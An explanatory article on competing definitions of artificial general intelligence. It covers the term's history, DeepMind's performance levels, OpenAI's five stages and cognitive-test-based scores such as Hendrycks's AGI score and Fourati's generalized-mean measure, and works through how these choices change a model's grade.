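# What counts as artificial general intelligence: competing definitions and the moving bar

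## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability across many kinds of task. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. They disagree widely about how many kinds of task an AGI must handle and how well it must perform them. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model, Astra. The science journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while current systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

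### A second name for an old aim

The roboticist Rodney Brooks credits the phrase "artificial intelligence" to John McCarthy, who wrote a proposal with three others, dated 31 August 1955, for a workshop at Dartmouth the following year. Researchers in the new field had a broad aim: they hoped to find a path to machines that could think for themselves. As IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts, that goal proved elusive over the following decades, while engineers made much greater progress on machines that were each competent in only one domain that takes intelligence in people, such as playing chess, diagnosing patients or driving.

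Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, recalled his student years in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took his doctorate in mathematics because the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments had so little to do with what he privately called "real AI". The 1990s brought an "AI winter", one of the field's recurring slumps, and Goertzel told Musser that people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". "AI" had come to describe mostly narrow work, and those who held to the original aim had no separate word for it.

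### Two independent namings

The first known use of the term came from outside Goertzel's circle. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used "artificial general intelligence" in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper he wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating molecular factories, or military production fully automated by advanced AI, would push evenly matched powers towards striking first. By AGI he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included managing a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain's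 design or be "conscious".

Later authors often quote this definition, sometimes only in part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, drops the words "industrial or military". Without them, Gubrud's sentence reads like a general account of human-like ability, although he was describing a machine that could do industrial and military work.

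People who had not read Gubrud coined the term again a few years later. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same idea, but that term implied that existing systems were weak, which did not fit the chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used it in a different sense, concerning whether programs have minds. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. It had the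 merit of echoing the "general intelligence" of psychology, the g factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

The participants remember the details differently. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, date the proposal to 2001 and credit Legg alone. Goertzel was less sure in a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. He said the proposal came from either Legg or the entrepreneur Peter Voss, in a private email discussion where another researcher, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence" because Chinese puts the words in that order. Voss told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. Burnell and colleagues also cite Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a 2007 date, while Goertzel remembers 2005.

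Goertzel learned after the book was out that Gubrud had used the term first. He told MIRI that they met at the 2009 AGI conference, and he has joked that he is waiting for some Russian to turn up with a 1953 paper. Nobody involved traces the term back further than 1997. The press accounts that date it to the mid-twentieth century are wrong, since the phrase from that period is "artificial intelligence".

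The two origins also set different standards. Gubrud measured his systems against the human brain at work. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, does not mention humans. It requires a system to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. A machine could meet this definition while being far less or far more capable than an ordinary adult.

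Goertzel had practical reasons for not attaching a precise test to the term. He wanted to build a community, and people who disagreed about method could all use the term without one. He also told MIRI that a main goal was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. At a first workshop in 2006, he found that many AI researchers had been hiding an interest in general intelligence because they feared for their reputations. He kept the annual conferences, which began in 2008, neutral on how to build such a machine so that logicians, neuroscientists and roboticists could all attend.

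### Breadth and level

Much of the later confusion comes from treating two properties as one. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Performance level is how well it does a task, usually measured against a group of humans. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models were the reverse, and Musser describes them as barely articulate yet general.

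A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that prediction differs from a narrow task such as chess, because nobody can predict the next word of arbitrary text without acquiring grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. On this argument, training on a single task produces ability at an open-ended set of others, which is how an early model could do many tasks, though poorly.

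*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, treats performance and generality as the two core dimensions of AGI. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The two properties are separate in principle, but nobody can measure generality without first choosing a performance level. Suppose a model attempts a hundred kinds of task, beats the typical adult at thirty of them and beats experts at five. Its generality is then a hundred, thirty or five kinds of task, depending on the level required.

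The best-known test of machine intelligence is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses in text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an observer could answer. Morris and colleagues agree that it is easier to establish what a machine can do than whether it thinks, but they consider his test insufficient for identifying AGI. They write that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people, and that language models already pass some versions of it. A judge's verdict also doesn't show which tasks the machine could perform, or how well.

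Researchers today rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let anyone compare two systems on the same material. If the tasks are public, a model may have seen the questions and answers in its training text, and a high score may then reflect recall. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test items and independent checks. Morris and colleagues add that passing a well-chosen set of tasks may not show that a system is an AGI, although failing them may show that it is not.

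### The choices in a definition

To decide whether a real system counts as artificial general intelligence, we need a definition that specifies at least six things: whom to compare the system with, which tasks to include, whether physical work counts, how reliable the system must be, which outside tools it may use, and whether to measure what it can do or what people do with it.

The same system can pass or fail depending on which people it is compared with. A clumsy program for translating Portuguese into English would rank near the top of a random sample of British adults, most of whom know no Portuguese, but might rank near the bottom of a group fluent in both languages. For every grade above their lowest, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an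 upper secondary education. Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so even the same researchers have not settled on one group. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets a higher bar by requiring work at the level of experts.

Gubrud drew the range of tasks from industry and the military, while OpenAI's 2018 charter uses economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues object that a purely economic list may miss abilities without a clear price, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. A definition also needs a rule for combining results across tasks. Morris and colleagues require a system to reach the chosen level on *most* cognitive tasks, which allows some failures. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and hold that a system that lags behind humans in even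 one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. A system with an uneven (or "jagged") profile, far above human level in some faculties and below it in others, may therefore meet the first standard but fail the second.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tasks for judging AGI, and one of them, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, requires a robot. METR counts only non-physical work. Morris and colleagues say physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required, though they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Leaving physical work out makes a definition much easier to meet, because a machine that could replace every office worker would qualify even if it could not do a simple physical task like making a bed.

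Reliability gets too little attention. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex task with many steps, so a tester must decide whether one success is enough. Reliability matters more as the work gets longer. If a system gets each step right 99 times in 100 and cannot repair its mistakes, it will complete a project of 100 such steps only about 37 per cent of the time. METR's definition includes complex projects that last months, so even a small rate of uncorrected error would disqualify a system. Morris and colleagues require reliability on shorter work too, and hold that a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not dependably correct has breadth without sufficient performance.

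A definition also has to settle whether to count the tools a model uses. A modern AI product includes a harness, the software that feeds the model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, and often a search engine or a calculator. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and because people use the whole. They acknowledge that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of historical memory also stops testing memory once the system can look up the answer. At a minimum, the researchers want the human participants to have the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but does not settle what it measures.

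Finally, a definition may concern what a system could do or the effects it has had. Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating the ability should be enough, since law, ethics or public resistance can keep a capable system out of use, and a definition that requires deployment would make AGI depend on such obstacles. Others have tied the term to economic results. METR lists thresholds of 100 billion dollars in profits and of 10 per cent growth in world output. These results are easier to check than a claim about potential, but they come late and depend on prices, competitors and regulators as well as on the system.

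### Three uses of one word

In practice, these choices lead to three main uses of the term. Some people treat AGI as a matter of degree, so that any broadly competent system has some of it. This fits Goertzel's remark that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and it allowed Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig to announce in 2023 that AGI was already here. A more common use sets a threshold at the human level. METR defines AGI in the usual way, as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

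In the third use, AGI means intelligence beyond the human level. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University article, treats AGI as another name for superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans in all relevant or useful domains". Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term this way. Goertzel and his fellow pioneers kept the two ideas apart, although they expected machines to move from AGI to superintelligence. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

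Gubrud's 1997 paper already covers both the second and third uses, since it describes systems that "rival or surpass" the brain. He did not separate the two because a machine that merely equalled a person would never tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and stored facts, and could be copied without educating each copy for twenty years. He concluded that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability.

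## AGI as a matter of degree

Treating AGI as a matter of degree requires a scale for measuring how much of it a system has. The best known is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. They modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and policymakers discuss cars that can do only part of the driving.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The scale is a grid of six levels of performance and two classes of generality. Narrow systems do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. General systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, which require some control over one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues place example systems in the grid but describe the placements as approximate.

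| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | services that pass tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none |
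| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The chatbots of 2023 also appear at Level 2 in the narrow column for the few tasks they did as well as a typical skilled adult, such as writing short essays and simple code.

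The comparison with skilled adults starts only at Level 2, so a task that few people can do is easy to pass at Level 1 and hard at Level 2. Morris and colleagues don't always make that comparison. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but their rule calls for comparing it with people who can draw.

The researchers compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. Three of these, covered in the previous section, are that a definition should include both generality and performance, should not require physical skill, and should count what a system could do even if nobody deploys it. The researchers also hold that a definition should concern what a system accomplishes, not how it works inside, so an AGI need not be conscious. They want test tasks to resemble things people value in real life, even when such tasks are harder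 to score than an exam. Finally, they want a definition to mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, which is why the framework has levels.

Realistic testing can conflict with the rule about deployment. Morris and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results. The same system could therefore get different grades depending on whether skilled prompt writers or ordinary users tested it.

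Morris and colleagues also use the levels to classify other definitions of AGI. They assign Level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They assign Level 4 to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they think Level 2 fits many of the remaining definitions best. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about everything a system can do, but disagree because one uses "AGI" to mean Level 1 and the other uses it to mean Level 4.

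### How a mixed record becomes one grade

A system earns a level by performing at that level or above on most cognitive tasks, and its grade is the highest level it earns. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", and the grade of a system that is much better at some tasks than others can depend entirely on that share.

Current models perform unevenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes models that have trouble applying common sense, updating their knowledge and understanding other people's minds.

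Suppose testers agree on 100 cognitive tasks. A model performs at the Expert level on 40 of them, such as answering science questions and writing code. It is Competent on another 20 and Emerging on 25, and it does worse than an unskilled adult on the last 15, such as noticing its own mistakes. The model is therefore at least Competent on 60 tasks and at least Emerging on 85.

If "most" means more than half, this model is a Competent AGI, a level that Morris and colleagues think may bring rapid social change. If it means 80 per cent, the model is only an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. If it means 90 per cent, the model gets no grade, because even Level 1 requires it to match an unskilled person on most tasks and it does so on only 85. Becoming superhuman at its 40 strongest tasks would not raise its level under any of these definitions.

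Morris and colleagues describe the required share inconsistently. They write that testers can assume a system has a given level once it passes the majority of a future benchmark, but soon afterwards say the share will be very high, though probably not 100 per cent. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. By that test, the 15 failures would disqualify the model whatever the value of *p*.

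Morris and colleagues tolerate some failures because people are generally intelligent without performing consistently at everything. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because people can often compensate for a weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* gives the example of a procrastinating student who works harder after a bad midterm grade, and contrasts it with a chess-endgame task on which the coding agent Claude Code seemed to lack metacognition, even with feedback and tools. The paper concedes that a later release may fix that particular failure. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, particularly metacognitive ones, should be required. If every level required a system to notice its own mistakes, the model in the example would not qualify for any level.

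The result also depends on how testers divide the tasks. If they split each of the 15 weak tasks into three, the list grows to 130 tasks and the share at Competent or better falls from 60 to 46 per cent. If Level 2 requires a bare majority, the model no longer qualifies, although its abilities have not changed. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) object that the Levels leave unresolved which tasks should count and how to sample a system's generality.

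A stricter rule removes the need to define "most". *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each. A system reaches a level only if it clears the threshold in every family. One low score can therefore keep a system at a lower level even if it is useful nearly everywhere else, and somebody still has to choose the families.

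Another remedy is to grade breadth as well. Morris and colleagues' table has only two columns for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, the highest for a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. On such a scale, testers could report that the example model is Competent across a moderate range of tasks, without deciding whether 60 out of 100 makes it general.

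### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has graded progress by the role a system can fill. It showed its employees a list of five stages on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. As Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives them, the stages are:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
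4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation

PYMNTS, drawing on Bloomberg's report, adds that a Reasoner should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that an Agent can act for a user for several days. OpenAI believed at the time it was at the first stage and approaching the second.

Roles are easier to observe than percentiles, because anyone can check whether a program worked for three days without help. But most of these short definitions don't set a standard of quality, so a program that works badly for three days could still count as an Agent. The stages also don't have to come in order. AlphaFold arguably aids invention, which would put it at the fourth stage even though it cannot hold a conversation.

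AI systems have advanced considerably since 2024 when graded by role. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts of AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. If these accounts are right, the systems qualify as Agents and arguably as Innovators. But both examples come from mathematics and software, so they would do little to raise a grade based on performance across most cognitive tasks.

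Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale where AI can serve as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or a fully autonomous agent. They point out that people may prefer a low level of autonomy even for a very capable system. They expected that full autonomy would probably require at least Virtuoso AGI, whereas OpenAI puts Agents in the middle of its list. Part of the difference is in the meaning of "agent". Morris and colleagues mean a system that acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed, which requires much more than the ability to take actions.

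It is also unclear where AGI belongs among OpenAI's five stages, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. None of them is called AGI. The last stage requires doing the work of a whole organisation, which no individual can do alone. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence near this point, describing it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Level 5 on DeepMind's earlier scale requires less, because a system could beat every individual at each task and still achieve less than a large company.

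### Percentages of the way to AGI

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview of 1 April 2026, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived. Brockman said that people define AGI differently, and that current models are superhuman at many tasks but still struggle with some very basic ones. He thought deciding where to draw the line was, for now, more of a "vibe" than science. When Kantrowitz concluded that he was not there yet, Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there." He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

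Testifying the following month in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that we are 80 per cent of the way to AGI (Lopatto, 2026).

Brockman's April answer was probably about progress towards AGI, because he went on to say that "we're quite close" and in court he spoke of the way to AGI. Taken literally, though, the answer may describe how far he had come towards agreeing with Huang. A person can be 75 per cent convinced that a label fits without thinking that a quarter of the work remains.

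Progress could mean the share of tasks that AI can do. In the same interview, Brockman said that new models in December 2025 had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent. Researchers could measure such a share if they had a list of tasks and a standard of success, but Brockman gave neither. The share would also be a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs. Suppose a job combines ten tasks, and a system has an 80 per cent chance of being able to do each one. If the chances are independent, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of being able to do all ten. In practice a system's weaknesses tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true figure would lie between 11 and 80 per cent.

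*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out a procedure for calculating an AGI score from tests in ten cognitive domains, so readers can see where a system is weak. Brockman's figure, by contrast, has no published components, and he called it a matter of his "own personal definition".

The 80 per cent figure measures the share of time or effort required only if the remaining work is no harder than what came before. Gary Marcus doubts that current methods can finish that work. R&D World set Brockman's April remark beside Marcus's view that language models' faults are structural and that the models often fail on things unlike their training material. If he is right, a developer could keep improving such models without ever completing the last fifth. His examples, such as a model that draws five hands when someone asks for three, come from a talk in October 2025. Newer models may no longer make these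 mistakes, but the underlying fault could remain.

Brockman's two figures are close, but the gaps he described seem to differ. In April, he pointed to basic tasks that the models could not yet do well. In court, according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), he said that smart and capable models were "not fully connected to the world" and that society was still working out how to integrate them. Part of this second gap concerns deployment, which Morris and colleagues would not count against a system.

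### Names and human baselines

Grades can distinguish between systems that a single threshold would group together. Under a yes-or-no test, a chess program and a model that just misses the human level on most tasks both fail. Morris and colleagues also use their levels to think about risk before any final threshold. They expect large-scale job displacement to become a concern around Expert AGI, and the most extreme dangers to emerge mostly at the two levels above it.

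The names of the levels can mislead, however. Morris and colleagues call ChatGPT and Llama 2 "Emerging AGI", and anyone who drops the adjective can claim that AGI arrived in 2023, although the same researchers say that Level 2 is closer to what many people had meant by the term. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) similarly calls the leading systems of its day "Embryonic AGI". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the term more sparingly. It places agents built on language models at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 and does not call them AGI. Even to count as a "Baby AGI", a system must improve itself at a set rate in several domains, among other requirements. These differences are about naming, so people who disagree about them could still agree on every test result.

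A more serious problem is that percentiles require data about people. For each task, testers need results from a sample of adults who have the skill, and a rule for deciding who has it. The top grades need large samples, because in a group of 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the one or two best performers. No ordinary sample can show that a system beats everyone, and Burnell and colleagues note that it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. Competitive chess players have ratings, but nobody ranks people on most mental tasks. Even the finding that models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond does not show what percentage of those experts a model beats, so testers cannot use it to distinguish Competent from Expert.

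Burnell and colleagues described the Levels in 2026 as a first step. They judged that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure the cognitive abilities of AI systems, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They proposed giving people and machines the same tests under the same conditions, but illustrated this with three hypothetical systems and graded no real one. Without such test results for real systems, any level assigned to a 2026 model is an estimate. Strong performance in science, mathematics and coding supports a high grade on those tasks, but a model's overall grade depends on how it compares with people in the areas that existing tests barely cover.

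## Matching an educated adult: scores built on human cognitive tests

Psychologists have measured human mental abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers now use their tests to judge how close a machine is to AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The test based on this definition is a list of tasks worth 100 points in all, and a system that earns every point counts as an AGI. The paper gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, 27 points and its GPT-5, from 2025, 57.

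The standard is the ability of one well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all educated adults. Physical skills and economic value do not count. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a sign of AGI, and they do not offer their score as a forecast of which jobs machines will take over.

### The theory behind the ten domains

The tasks fall into ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for the theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method. Researchers give many different tests to a large group of people and look at which scores correlate. If people who can repeat long lists of digits can usually repeat long lists of words too, the researchers infer that both tests draw on a common ability.

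Decades of such studies produced a three-layer hierarchy. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle layer contains fewer, broader abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, and the top layer is general intelligence, or *g*. Most major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to published criticism of it. They test narrow abilities because a machine can often complete a complex task indirectly, for example by looking up a fact it cannot recall.

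Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total. In people, scores on reasoning tests strongly predict scores on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for machines, so they weight the domains equally, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 per cent instead, and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51 per cent.

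### How a task earns points

To score a system, a person has to judge whether it can do each task, using the paper's descriptions, examples and, often, a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that graders may arrive at different totals. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a developer trained its model on the published ones.

Many of the points depend on reaching a fixed mark. In science, a system earns one point for the top grade in one Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at school for university credit, and two points for top grades in two. The subjects are physics, chemistry and biology, and a top grade in the third adds nothing. For inductive reasoning, graders use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that ask which shape completes a pattern. The researchers keep two private sets of these and present them both as pictures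 and in words. In each format, a system earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and two points for reaching the 90th.

Another four points depend on not making things up. A system earns them only if, without searching the web, it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 40 to 6 per cent would be much more useful but would gain none of these points.

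The tests of long-term memory storage resemble everyday work. A grader gives the system a telephone number, a 3,000-word story or a new procedure for cleaning up a data file. The grader then checks what the system has retained in a separate session, typically after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In one example, a user asks the system to use the Oxford comma, and it must still do so a week later without a reminder.

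These pass marks require different levels of ability. On tests of fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, a system has to match a typical well-educated adult. Full marks on the Raven's puzzles require the 90th percentile, and the top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among students who chose to take the exam. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. One point is for generating a short realistic video. No person can do this unaided, but the researchers defend it as a stand-in for human imagination.

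Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so many well-educated adults would fall short of a standard that is supposed to describe them. How far short is unknown, because the paper gives no scores for people on the whole set of tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote the Google DeepMind framework described earlier, say that this and other attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5's 57 per cent is a share of the points on the list, and without human scores nobody can say how it compares with the result an ordinary graduate would get.

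### An uneven profile

The domain scores tell us much more than the totals. Each domain below is worth ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
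| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | repeat a telephone number from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech, keep a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
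| Speed | react to a signal, compare two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 fully met the standard in mathematics and in reading and writing, but showed no appreciable ability to store new long-term memories. These scores are direct evidence of the uneven profile that many researchers attribute to current AI. GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 was also uneven. Ten of the points came from processing images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the table could not do at all, and none came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

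The table probably understates the unevenness, because each domain's score is capped at ten points. A model that solved every problem in research mathematics would get the same score as one that could do the calculus exercises. A system could be far beyond any adult in some domains by the time it reached adult level in its weakest.

The scores in GPT-5's row add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Of the 43 points it lost, ten were for memory storage, where it scored zero, and seven were for being slow at simple tasks. An inability to retain anything new therefore lowers the total only slightly more than slowness does, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

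According to the researchers, users may not notice that a model lacks lasting memory because developers often compensate with a large context window, the amount of material the model can take in at once. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase at the start of each session, but this is expensive and works poorly for projects that require weeks of accumulated experience. Web search similarly compensates for unreliable recall. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is likely to arrive.

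### Whether strengths can make up for a missing ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging scores across domains because an average assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, which decision theorists call compensability. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires at least adequate competence in every essential ability. On this view, a system that excels at mathematics but cannot retain anything new is not general.

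Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalized mean. Write each of the ten domain scores as a number from 0 to 1, and call them s₁ to s₁₀. The formula raises each score to a power *p*, takes the average, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to low scores. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system scored on only two domains, with 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

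For GPT-5, the geometric mean is the tenth root of

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3

which is 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If memory storage rose from 0 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the geometric mean would jump to about 0.49, while the ordinary average would only go from 0.57 to 0.58. The average barely reflects the missing ability, and the geometric mean reflects nothing else until the system has at least a little of it.

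To avoid this collapse, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, one millionth. The final measure then averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is half the area under the curve:

Area score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The results, in per cent, are:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
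| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati uses a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than the sum of the published domain scores, but this makes little difference. The 16 per cent at *p* = 0 is more misleading because it depends heavily on the number that replaces the zero score. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve the result. The area score is much less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

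The 24 per cent score depends heavily on the range of *p*. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46 per cent, because the negative half of the range contributes almost nothing. Fourati supports the stricter figure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales need not agree.

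Multiplying scores also makes sense only if a zero means that the ability is absent, but many zeros on this list mean that a system missed a pass mark. GPT-5 got zero for avoiding false answers even though it answers many factual questions correctly. The problem gets worse when the method is used within a domain. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned seven points out of ten but failed a card-sorting test worth one point, and Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean lowers its score in that domain from 70 to 19 per cent. If graders kept dividing abilities into smaller skills, most systems, and probably most people, would fail at something and score close to zero.

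The objection to the average still holds in the most important case. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would average 90 per cent, but its area score under Fourati's formula would be about 38. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn that the total could be misleading, because such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence. The two papers use essentially the same test results and differ only in how they summarise them.

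### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework covers ten faculties and does not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several basic faculties together.

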